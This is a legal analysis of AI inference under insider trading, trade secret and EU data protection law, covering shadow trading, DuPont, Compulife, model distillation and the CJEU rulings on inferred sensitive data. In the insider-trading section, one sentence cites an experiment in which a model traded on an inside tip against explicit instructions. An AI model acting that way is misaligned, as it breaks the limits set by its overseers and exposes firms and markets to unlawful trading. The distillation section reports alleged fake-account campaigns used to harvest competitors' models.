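Suppose an analyst infers from public data that a company is a takeover target and decides to buy its shares. Before she places the order, a friend at the company's bank tells her about the deal in breach of his duty. Her reasons for buying have not changed, but she now has inside information.

American appeals courts disagree about whether she can go ahead. In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, required proof that the trader used the information. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, favoured requiring proof only that the trader knowingly possessed it. The SEC adopted a similar test in its Rule 10b5-1, under which a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information when she traded.

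Under a use test, a firm could defend a trade by showing that its AI model still recommended it when run again without the tainted document. Human traders rarely have such an argument. Under the SEC's test, this comparison would not help a trader who had read the document, and neither would an AI analysis that she commissioned as an alibi.

The awareness test is hard to apply when a confidential file enters a system automatically and no employee reads it, because the information may influence a trade without any person being aware of it.

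### Inside knowledge of one company, trades in another

A person can also use inside information about one company to infer something about another. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a biopharmaceutical company. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, he learned that Medivation was about to be acquired at a significant premium, and within minutes he bought call options in Incyte, another biopharmaceutical company. Incyte's share price rose when the Medivation deal became public, and he sold at a large profit.

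Nobody had given Panuwat any secret information about Incyte. The SEC sued him under the "shadow trading" theory, which treats inside information about one company as potentially material to a similar one. The trial court accepted this theory, reasoning that both companies belonged to the same niche of the biopharmaceutical market, so news about Medivation was material to Incyte (*Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, The Regulatory Review).

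The SEC also had to show that Panuwat owed a duty to Medivation. The law firm Proskauer describes three possible grounds for that duty. Medivation's insider trading policy restricted trades in other companies' shares, Panuwat had signed an agreement not to use its confidential information for personal benefit, and agency law restricts what employees can do with information their employer entrusts to them. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. In September 2024 the judge refused a new trial and ordered him to pay $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*.

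Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on June 11, 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that much of the hearing concerned the wording of Medivation's policy. The policy barred employees who had inside information from trading in "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat argued that this list was complete and that Incyte was not on it, because Incyte and Medivation made different drugs for different cancers.

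Judge VanDyke called the SEC's broader reading of the policy a "stretch". Judge Nguyen suggested that the SEC could win even if one of the jury instructions was wrong, as long as some evidence showed the companies were competitors. Akin Gump thought Panuwat might get a new trial at most. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory.

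An outsider who made the same inference about Incyte after the public announcement would have done nothing wrong. Panuwat's inference was a problem because he drew it from confidential information. Whether that made his trade unlawful may depend on how his employer worded one policy.

The theory matters for AI because models are good at finding companies whose share prices move together. If a bank's model has read the confidential papers for one merger, it could find dozens of other shares likely to rise with the news. Blocking trades in the merging companies would not prevent trades in these other shares. Michael and colleagues suggest that the current SEC may be less interested in shadow trading, but warn that some confidentiality agreements forbid using deal information for any financial benefit.

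### The European rule

Article 8 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone who possesses inside information from using it to buy or sell securities, even if doing so breaches no duty. Article 7 defines inside information as precise, price-sensitive information about a company or its securities that is not public. Read literally, the rule restricts how information is used, so it could cover a conclusion that an outsider reached alone.

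Poelzig and Dittrich distinguish between inside information in an AI system's input and inside information in its output. If only published information goes in, the input creates no insider trading problem, however quickly the system reads it. If a user uploads a confidential document, or the system finds one by hacking, the ban on insider trading applies to trades that use the document.

If a model concludes that a rival is about to buy the food company, that output is precise and price-sensitive, and only the user knows it. Poelzig and Dittrich accept that such a conclusion would generally fit the definition of inside information in Article 7. However, Recital 28 protects the user by exempting research based on publicly available data.

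Information can be publicly available even if nobody has published it. The British regulator's handbook gives the example of a passenger who sees a factory on fire from a train. It treats the fire as public, even if few people saw it, because the passenger learned of it by legitimately observing a public event. The test is whether members of the public could obtain the information without infringing rights of privacy, property or confidentiality. Details of the damage that the passenger could learn only by breaking into the factory would fail this test.

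Poelzig and Dittrich apply the same reasoning to satellite pictures of supermarket car parks, which investors use to forecast sales, and to social media posts. They mention a report that the AI company Dataminr uncovered the Volkswagen emissions scandal from Twitter messages three days before the market reacted. The test is whether information is legally available, so it doesn't matter that few investors could have done this analysis.

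The protection is limited, partly because it comes from Recital 28, and a recital is not one of a regulation's operative rules. Under the same recital, research can be inside information before its release if the market routinely expects it and it helps to set prices. An influential research firm could therefore have to treat its own AI-generated forecast as inside information until it publishes, even if every input was public.

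American and European law treat accidental leaks differently. If a stranger on a train overhears two directors discussing a bid, she can usually trade in the United States, because the directors did not leak the information for personal benefit. In the EU she may not use what she heard, because it is inside information. If she instead infers the bid from public data, she can generally trade in either place.

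### Is better analysis an unfair advantage?

Some scholars think this freedom favors investors with powerful computers too much. In 2016 the legal scholar Yesha Yadav warned of "structural insider trading" by algorithms. As Poelzig and Dittrich describe the concern, such systems process so much data so quickly that their users have an advantage over other investors comparable to an insider's.

Poelzig and Dittrich reply that insider trading law is meant to give investors a level playing field, and that they have one if they can all lawfully obtain the data. An investor who lacks the skill to analyse it can hire someone who has it. They add that companies such as Bloomberg sell access to alternative data, the industry's term for sources like satellite images and social media posts. These points show that investors have equal legal access, but not that most of them can afford to compete.

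A study by Ed deHaan and colleagues gives some idea of how large the gap can be. They built an "AI analyst" and let it adjust the past portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020 (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). It used 170 variables from public sources, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of company earnings calls.

The system was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers first trained it on data from 1980 to 1990 and then retrained it each year on a growing body of past data, according to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025). Each quarter it worked as follows:

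1. It sorted shares into ten groups by how well it expected them to perform.
2. Where it could, it replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares that it rated more highly, keeping the fund's risk level and number of holdings about the same.
3. It sold particularly bad holdings and put the money into an index fund.
4. The researchers recorded the result and reset the portfolio to the fund's real holdings for the next quarter.

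The fund managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst added another $17.1 million a quarter and outperformed 93% of the managers. DeHaan's team spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

These results partly support Yadav's concern. Everyone could obtain the data, but even professional managers had left most of its value unused. DeHaan told Walsh that such information is "expensive to know, even when datasets themselves are freely available". A small investor with the same legal access is still at a disadvantage.

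But the study also supports the reply. The system relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, and its advantage came from analysing them better. Walsh notes that an investment firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts. Investors have always differed in skill and budget, and insider trading law was never meant to equalise them. The study also measured how well the system could predict returns, which is different from working out a particular secret such as a merger.

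The $17.1 million comes from a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed in the past. In effect, the simulation gave one team in 1990 a method that did not yet exist. Suzie Noh, one of deHaan's co-authors, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool. The system also changed about half of its holdings each quarter. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that trading costs are especially damaging to strategies with high turnover, although researchers disagree about how large those costs are.

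Backtests can also go wrong when future information leaks into them. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes a 2023 study which reported that machine learning could pick funds that beat the market by 2.4% a year after costs. Other researchers later traced the result to a coding error that had given the algorithms future data. Language models have a related problem, since their training data may include text about past share prices.

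Live tests avoid this problem because nobody knows the future prices yet. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) had an AI system assess about 1,000 of the largest American companies in real time, and reports that its assessments predicted returns. The system appeared to be better at recognising good prospects than at spotting companies in serious trouble. But *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude knowledge of the future, reports that the agents earned only the return that comes from exposure to the market. It is still unclear how large an advantage language models give investors in live markets.

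Models can also infer what other investors are about to do. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) used data from 1990 to 2023 to predict whether American fund managers would buy, sell or hold each share in the next quarter. Their model was right 71% of the time. But the shares whose trades were hardest to predict later outperformed those whose trades were easiest to predict by about 4.2 percentage points a year. The model was therefore least accurate about the trades that would have been most valuable to know in advance.

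### When the system contains inside information

Investors' orders can be MNPI, so a firm that handles them must keep them away from its own traders. Virtu Americas traded for its own profit and carried out orders for large institutional customers. The SEC alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 the firm failed to keep its own traders from seeing those orders. According to its complaint, "virtually all employees" could access a database that showed each order's customer name, security, price and volume.

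The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records that Virtu Americas settled in December 2025 and agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations. As part of the settlement, the SEC dropped its claims that the firm had misled customers about its safeguards. The case did not involve AI, but it matters here because the penalty did not depend on proof that anyone had traded on the orders. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to maintain written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of MNPI, and investment advisers have a similar duty.

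Firms usually meet this duty with information barriers, which stop confidential information from passing between departments. For example, a bank's merger advisers cannot share their files with its traders. An AI system can undermine this barrier if it puts both departments' documents into a shared knowledge base. A trader might then ask an innocent question and get an answer that depends on a merger file, without seeing the file.

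Michael and colleagues recommend separating data by deal and by contractual restriction, limiting which models and employees can access it, and recording where it came from and when the firm received it. The date matters because old information is less likely to be material. They caution against relying only on written instructions, because in a 2023 Apollo Research experiment a model traded on an inside tip after being told not to.

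As of July 2026, there appear to be no reported cases about insider trading by or through an AI model. If the SEC brings one, it will probably focus on the people around the model. An employee who knowingly gives a trading model confidential data may have the guilty knowledge that the offence requires, and a court may attribute that knowledge to the firm. Employees who deliberately avoid finding out what the model can read also risk liability.

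European law may hold the firm liable more directly. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that whoever uses an autonomous trading system is responsible for its trades, because the system is not a legal person. They read Article 8 as referring to possession of inside information, which does not necessarily require that any individual knew about it. Article 9 gives companies a defence if they took effective measures to stop employees from trading on inside information. Poelzig and Dittrich explore whether it could also cover firms that design their AI systems to comply. EU rules separately require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls against market abuse.

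Michael and colleagues think the duty to maintain reasonable policies may be a more direct risk for American firms than an insider trading charge. But what the duty requires for AI is unclear. Courts assess reasonableness partly by what other firms do, and the industry has not settled on standard controls. In the Virtu litigation, lawyers for both sides agreed there were no directly relevant cases on Section 15(g), according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

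## Is it lawful to work out a competitor's trade secret?

An investor may trade on a takeover she has inferred because she has breached no duty. A rival that infers how the food company dries its fruit has clearer legal protection, because American and European statutes expressly allow people to discover a trade secret for themselves. But in two cases American courts have treated collecting openly visible information as improper, and AI companies now disagree about whether a competitor may learn from their models' answers.

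### What the statutes permit

Two American statutes govern most trade secret disputes. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, and Congress added a federal right to sue in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, calls their main provisions almost identical. Under both, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

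1. It has economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it.
2. Those people cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.
3. Its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Both statutes also give the same examples of improper means, such as theft, bribery and misrepresentation. But the federal definition in the U.S. Code excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". The Uniform Act's text has no such exclusion, although its official commentary lists reverse engineering and independent invention as proper means.

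A rival that buys the company's dried fruit and studies it under a microscope is reverse engineering the process. One that starts from physics and runs its own experiments is deriving it independently. A model that infers the process from the company's job adverts and delivery records fits best under "any other lawful means", because it starts from traces of the company's own activity and neither of the other descriptions quite fits.

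In the European Union, Article 3 of the Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) permits independent discovery. It also permits people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on the market or that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Any other practice is allowed if it conforms with "honest commercial practices". Article 4 makes it unlawful to acquire a secret through conduct that violates those practices.

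Kilic's *Into Uncharted Waters* (2024) traces this idea to international treaties on unfair competition. The United States wanted the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, to treat trade secrets as property, but the final text only requires countries to act against dishonest practices. The difference could matter for AI, because the US federal statute protects any lawful method of discovery, while a European court could in principle find an otherwise lawful method dishonest.

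### Why the law tolerates the leak

In *Kewanee*, the case about synthetic crystals, the Supreme Court considered whether Ohio's trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law by giving inventors a reason not to publish. It found no conflict, because trade secret law offers so much weaker protection than patent law that few inventors would rely on it for something they could patent.

In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law against copying boat hulls by taking moulds from them, partly because the law restricted reverse engineering of products that anyone could buy.

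If AI models make secrets harder to keep, this reasoning still holds for inventions, because inventors would have more reason to apply for patents and publish. But patents do not cover customer lists or cost figures, so the owners of that kind of information would lose protection.

### Photographs from the air

In 1969 the chemical company DuPont was building a plant in Texas to make methanol by a secret process. The plant did not yet have a roof, and two photographers, working for a client they refused to name, flew over it and took pictures. DuPont said that a skilled person could deduce the process from the pictures.

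The photographers had stayed in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and breached no confidence. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, still held that they had used improper means. It relied on a legal commentary that condemned methods that fall below "generally accepted standards of commercial morality". The court refused to make DuPont guard against "nothing more than a school boy's trick" by building a temporary roof, which would have been enormously expensive.

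The court objected to how the photographers got their view of the plant, not to their deducing the process from it. It said that a competitor may use a process it discovers by reverse engineering or its own research, but may not avoid that work by taking the process from an owner who takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

Sprankling questions this logic. Aerial photography was already common in 1969, and the photographers could have taken pictures from a neighbouring building without liability. He thinks courts would probably decide the case differently now that anyone can view satellite images on Google Earth. However, the Supreme Court listed "aerial reconnaissance" among improper means in *Kewanee*, and a second appeals court has since relied on *Christopher* in a case about software.

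### Millions of insurance quotes

Compulife sells access to an encrypted database of life insurance rates. It also runs a website where anyone can get a free quote based on the database. Some competitors hired a hacker, who used a bot to request quotes for every combination of customer details in two ZIP codes. Sprankling reports that the bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, a job that would have taken people thousands of hours.

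The trial judge ruled for the competitors because every quote was public. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, rejected that reasoning in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). It accepted that a single quote was not a secret, but said taking enough of them must at some point amount to taking the database. Compulife had implicitly allowed the public to collect "as many quotes as is humanly possible", and a bot could collect many more. The court compared the bot's collection to photographing DuPont's plant from above, and sent the case back for a new decision on whether the scraping was improper.

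The second trial judge found that it was. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that finding in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), along with about $184,000 in compensatory damages and $368,000 in punitive damages. By then, estimates of how many quotes the bot had taken ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million, and nobody knew what share of the database this was. The court inferred that the share was substantial because Compulife had lost business while its quotes kept appearing on the competitors' site.

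McCarthy (2020) pointed out in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* that the first decision went against the trend of the two most recent appeals court decisions on scraping, which had narrowed liability under the federal hacking statute.

The 2024 decision is more cautious than the "humanly possible" passage suggests. The judges wrote that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the internet depends on it. They stressed that the competitors had copied the exact order of Compulife's code to get its system to answer their requests, and called this deceptive.

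The case also left two arguments untested. The competitors never claimed to have reverse engineered the database. Nor did the case test whether a defendant who had scraped a site lawfully could rely on the federal statute's exemption for "any other lawful means". The court noted in 2020 that Florida's statute doesn't expressly include this exemption, but it assumed that the two laws set the same standard.

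### A model that reads only public material

No court has decided whether using AI to discover a trade secret is improper, according to Sprankling. He accepts that *Compulife* tends to support an argument that it is, but expects courts to reject that argument for three reasons:

- Developers usually assemble training data without aiming at any particular secret, and a model that solves a problem combines facts from many sources instead of copying one competitor's website.
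- What counts as improper should change with technology, and AI is now an ordinary tool.
- Courts now see trade secret law mainly as a way to promote innovation, which gives them little reason to punish lawful acts for offending commercial morality.

The first argument is only partly convincing. A developer may have had no target when it trained the model, but a rival that asks the model to work out the food company's drying process has one. *Christopher* also gives the food company an argument, because the Fifth Circuit condemned people who avoid the work of discovery, and a model does much of that work for the rival.

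Still, the photographers in *DuPont* captured the process itself while it was exposed, and the competitors in *Compulife* copied pieces of the secret database. The food company's adverts are only evidence about its process, and the company chose to publish them. Neither decision clearly covers a rival that merely reasons from such material. A rival that opened fake accounts to collect it, or got round technical limits on the company's website, would be much closer to *Compulife*.

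An employee who works out a secret from inside the company is in a different position. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) describes how someone could ask a company's internal AI system about one component of a secret at a time, over many sessions, and later combine the answers. The answers come from confidential files that the employee normally has a duty to protect, even if each question looks harmless and the employee never opens a file.

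It can also be hard to tell whether a model has inferred a secret or remembered it. The American law firm Beck Reed Riden published *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* alongside its account of a study of 81 copyrighted books. Researchers trained models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books that were not used in that training, which suggests that they had already stored the text.

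The firm warns that models might store confidential business documents in the same way. That is less certain than for a popular book, which may be copied and quoted many times in the training data, while an internal memo may appear once or never. But if a model repeated a leaked memo, its user could not honestly call the result independent derivation. Clean-room procedures, which keep people who have seen a secret away from those building a rival product, are hard to apply to a model that has already been trained on it.

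### When a secret becomes too easy to find

Better inference could also end protection for secrets that nobody has tried to infer, because an owner has no trade secret claim, even against a thief, once others can readily ascertain the information by honest means. How the defendant actually got the information matters elsewhere in trade secret law, but not to this test.

Courts usually answer this by considering how much time, effort and money it would take to work out the secret. Sprankling cites a dispute between fireworks sellers, *Fireworks Spectacular v. Premier Pyrotechnics*, in which the court protected a list of potential customers because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. He argues that AI could probably produce such a list quickly. If courts measure difficulty by what AI can do, as he expects, many customer lists, prices and business methods will lose protection.

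He extends the argument to the formula for Coca-Cola. The company publishes most of the ingredients, and researchers have identified many of the aroma compounds in colas. He writes that an advanced model might therefore find the formula easily, and that the formula would then lose all protection.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, however, a secret does not become readily ascertainable just because someone could in theory reconstruct it from "scattered references" in published material. Sprankling replies that this makes sense only for people, who would need a great deal of time to find and combine the references.

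The Coca-Cola example also leaves out the cost of checking the answer. Suppose a rival asks a model how the food company dries its fruit and gets 20 equally plausible answers, one of which is right. If each trial run costs $50,000, finding the right answer will take 10.5 trials and cost $525,000 on average. If a better model narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5 trials and $75,000. A court might protect the process in the first case but not in the second, even though the process and the company's precautions were the same.

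A demonstration in court could also mislead, because someone who already knows the secret can write a prompt that steers a model towards it. The model's answer is then weak evidence that an honest competitor would have found the secret. Sprankling adds that a secret loses protection in practice only when a judge rules that it was readily ascertainable. Many secrets that could fail that test may therefore stay protected because nobody has challenged them.

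Owners may also have to do more to keep their secrets. Sprankling argues that if companies can foresee a model piecing together clues, reasonable precautions should include care with purchase orders, published articles and trade shows. *Christopher* suggests a limit, since the court would not require DuPont to build an expensive roof, and disguising every advert and delivery might cost a company much more.

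Anyone who lawfully discovers a secret may normally publish it, which ends the secret. Sprankling imagines a person who uses AI to find the Coca-Cola formula, has no use for it, and demands money to keep quiet. He says American states disagree about whether this counts as blackmail or extortion, and suggests that lawmakers amend both trade secret statutes to cover such demands.

### Training one model on another's answers

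AI developers depend heavily on trade secrets themselves. American courts are often reluctant to allow patents on algorithms, and in July 2026 Quinn Emanuel counted only 39 issued US patents for OpenAI. Trade secret protection lets a developer avoid publishing its methods, but it does not stop competitors from reverse engineering them.

Distillation tests how far that freedom goes. A developer sends many questions to an existing model, called the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the developer can acquire some of its abilities without obtaining its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

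The most serious accusations concern Chinese companies. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers for training, according to Beck Reed Riden. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had started distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

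These are allegations and press reports, not court findings. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors (quoted in Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times). Anthropic also describes distillation as "widely used and legitimate", so the dispute is about whose models a developer may distill and how the developer gets access to them.

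American companies also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His testimony does not settle whether this was lawful, and the lawsuit concerned a different dispute.

As of 2026, Beck Reed Riden knew of no published decision on whether distillation is trade secret misappropriation. A court ruled that year on xAI's trade secret claim against OpenAI, but that claim was about employees who had changed jobs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in June without allowing another amendment. She held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets.

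According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, a defendant accused of distilling a model would argue that this was ordinary reverse engineering, because it paid for a public service, studied how it worked and built a competing product. The model's developer would reply that it chose to release only answers and keep the model private. The firm thinks a court applying *Compulife* could easily find misappropriation, because a bot collects answers on a scale no person could match.

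The comparison with *Compulife* is weaker than this suggests. The insurance quotes came from the secret database, so copying enough of them meant copying part of it. A student model learns to behave like its teacher, but it does not receive the teacher's weights or training methods. The teacher's developer would have to persuade a court that the abilities themselves are a secret, even though it sells access to them to millions of people.

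The developer would have a simpler argument if the company had used fake accounts. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so a court could rule against a company that lied to get access without deciding whether distillation itself is improper. The developer would still have to show that the company had acquired a trade secret.

Copyright law may not help much against distillation, since American law does not protect works that AI generates alone. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of inconsistency. In September 2026 the Justice Department argued that OpenAI could train on copyrighted text without permission, while the government described Chinese training on American models' answers as a "malicious attack". The two positions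 are much easier to reconcile if the government objects to fake accounts and broken promises than if it objects to learning from somebody else's work.

### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

OpenAI's terms ban customers from using its models' answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms have similar restrictions. A customer who breaks these terms may be liable for breach of contract. It is much less clear whether the breach also counts as improper means.

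Sprankling writes that if Compulife had made visitors accept a licence that banned scraping, breaking it would "clearly" have been improper. Beck Reed Riden calls the effect of such terms an open question. The statutory list of improper means includes breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", but a promise not to build a competing model is not obviously a promise to keep anything secret.

European law more clearly lets contracts restrict reverse engineering. Article 3 of the directive protects people who study a product only if they have no valid legal duty to refrain, and a recital says that parties may agree to ban reverse engineering unless another law prevents it. One such law is the EU's Software Directive, which voids contract terms that stop a lawful user from observing, studying or testing how a program works. It is uncertain how far this protects someone who only sends questions to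 a model on another company's servers.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. If the food company bans AI analysis in the terms of its careers page, a rival could read the same adverts on a job board that has no such rule. Similarly, a start-up might build a product on a freely available model without knowing that the model's developer had distilled it from a competitor's model. American trade secret law would make the start-up liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the model contained an improperly obtained secret. Beck Reed Riden says it is not obvious how courts would apply that test to a model that anyone can download.

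## Does data protection law cover conclusions drawn about a person?

Trade secret law gives the food company little protection against a rival that infers its drying process, but data protection law often gives people more protection against inferences about them. Suppose a European supermarket runs a model on its customers' purchases and records that one of them is probably pregnant. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that record is her personal data, and almost certainly sensitive data, even though she never told the shop. In the United States, whether the law covers such a record depends mainly on which state the customer lives in. But even in Europe, some of people's rights over their data work badly, or not at all, for inferred data.

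### How inference gets round notice and consent

Notice and consent are source rules. They are the basis of what Solove and Hartzog call the individual control model in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (2024). If a shop asks a customer whether she is pregnant, she can decline to answer, but she has no such chance if the shop infers it from her purchases. Solove says consent then becomes a "farce".

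Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, so Solove's description of it as an opt-in law is too simple. Companies often rely on a contract or on their "legitimate interests" instead. Whichever ground they use, they must tell people what the data are for and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A shop that keeps receipts to handle refunds cannot simply start searching them for signs of pregnancy. The GDPR therefore restricts some inferences even when a company did not need consent to collect the data.

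The standard example is Target's pregnancy model, which Charles Duhigg described in the New York Times in 2012. Some parts of the story are much better attested than others. Duhigg's main source was Andrew Pole, a Target statistician who spoke on the record. Pole studied how shopping changed among women who had joined Target's baby-shower registry and given their due dates. He found about 25 products that together indicated pregnancy and used them to score other customers.

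The evidence is weaker for the famous part of the story, in which a father near Minneapolis reportedly complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, then apologised after learning that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from an unnamed employee who had taken part in the conversation. The anecdote doesn't show that the model had identified the daughter as pregnant, since shops also send baby coupons to people who are not pregnant.

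Target never published the model's accuracy. The sometimes-quoted 87% chance of pregnancy comes from a Target employee's example about an invented shopper. The company told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but would not say which. His story is good evidence that a retailer built such a model, but we can learn little from it about how well the model worked.

The registry also shows why refusing consent may not help. The women on it had volunteered their due dates, and Target used what it learned from them to draw conclusions about women who had volunteered nothing. Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) calls this an "inference economy", which produces a new category it calls "information that might be about you".

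A customer cannot control what a model infers about her by guarding her own data, because she can't tell which harmless details will help it make the inference. Solow-Niederman would regulate the relationships between the organisations that collect data, the organisations that process it and the people it affects. Under this approach, a regulator might limit what a shop's loyalty scheme can pass to an analytics firm, whether or not the data identify any shopper.

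### Is a conclusion about a person personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has twice considered whether this definition covers what somebody else thinks about a person, and its two rulings are hard to reconcile.

*YS and Others* (2014), decided under the directive that the GDPR replaced, concerned applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands. They asked to see the internal documents in which officials had set out the facts of their cases and analysed how the law applied. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, which an applicant could not do with a legal analysis.

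Three years later the Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It said that "any information" includes opinions and assessments if they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The comments recorded a view of Nowak's performance that could affect his career.

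A prediction that a customer is pregnant is much closer to the examiner's comments than to the legal analysis, because it is about her and the shop makes it to treat her differently. But the Court has not overruled *YS*, so a company could argue that its reasoning is like the Dutch officials' analysis, and that the customer may see her score but not how the company reached it.

The GDPR does not cover every conclusion. A model may learn that buyers of unscented lotion are more likely to be pregnant, but that pattern relates to no particular person until a shop applies it to a customer. The regulation also applies only to automated processing and filing systems, so it does not cover a colleague who guesses that a woman is pregnant and keeps the thought to herself.

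### When ordinary data reveal something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A recital to the GDPR defines health data as including any information about a disease or medical history "independent of its source", so the definition is not limited to information from sensitive sources such as a doctor's files. Since 2022, the CJEU has gone further and held that ordinary data can be sensitive if somebody could infer a sensitive fact from them.

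The first of these cases came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. A spouse's name is not sensitive in itself, but it usually indicates a person's sexual orientation. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), often called *OT* after the official who challenged the commission, the CJEU held that data are sensitive if they can reveal someone's orientation through "comparison or deduction".

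The Court could have decided otherwise based on the wording of Article 9, which refers to data "revealing" religion or political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction because it would weaken the protection. By the same reasoning, almost any list of couples could contain sensitive data, since a wife's name reveals that a man is probably heterosexual as readily as a husband's name reveals that he is probably gay or bisexual.

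In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), Meta had combined its members' Facebook data with records of their visits to other websites and apps, some of which dealt with health or religion. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, explains that such data are sensitive even if the company didn't mean to learn anything sensitive or the conclusion is wrong. If a healthy man reads about diabetes for his mother's sake, the record of his visit therefore gets the stricter protection given to sensitive data.

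In the same case, the Court also held that if a company collects a batch of data and cannot separate the items at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition.

In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not agreed to the use of their health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else in the household. The CJEU held that the orders were still health data, because a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough. It also held that EU law allows countries to let competitors bring such cases, so a company may be sued by competitors as well as penalised by its regulator.

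The CJEU was more restrained in *Case C-474/24* (July 2026), which concerned two Austrian anti-doping bodies that publish the names of banned athletes. One of them also names the drug. Four athletes objected. The Court repeated the broad test from the earlier cases but held that news of a ban does not normally reveal anything about health unless it mentions the substance or method, or its category. Even the drug's name is "generally insufficient". It becomes health data only if it can reveal a condition when combined with other information about the athlete. This could happen if she took the drug to treat an illness but had not applied for a medical exemption.

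The ruling helps companies argue that a weak clue is not sensitive by itself. But AI systems make it much easier to combine a clue with other information, and the Court did not specify which other information counts. That could include only what the publisher holds, or anything a reader could find with a search engine and a language model.

### What can a person do about an inference?

Since *Nowak*, a person can normally use the right of access to ask what a company has inferred about her. If the company made an automated decision with serious consequences for her, she can also ask about the logic behind it.

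The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, describes the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

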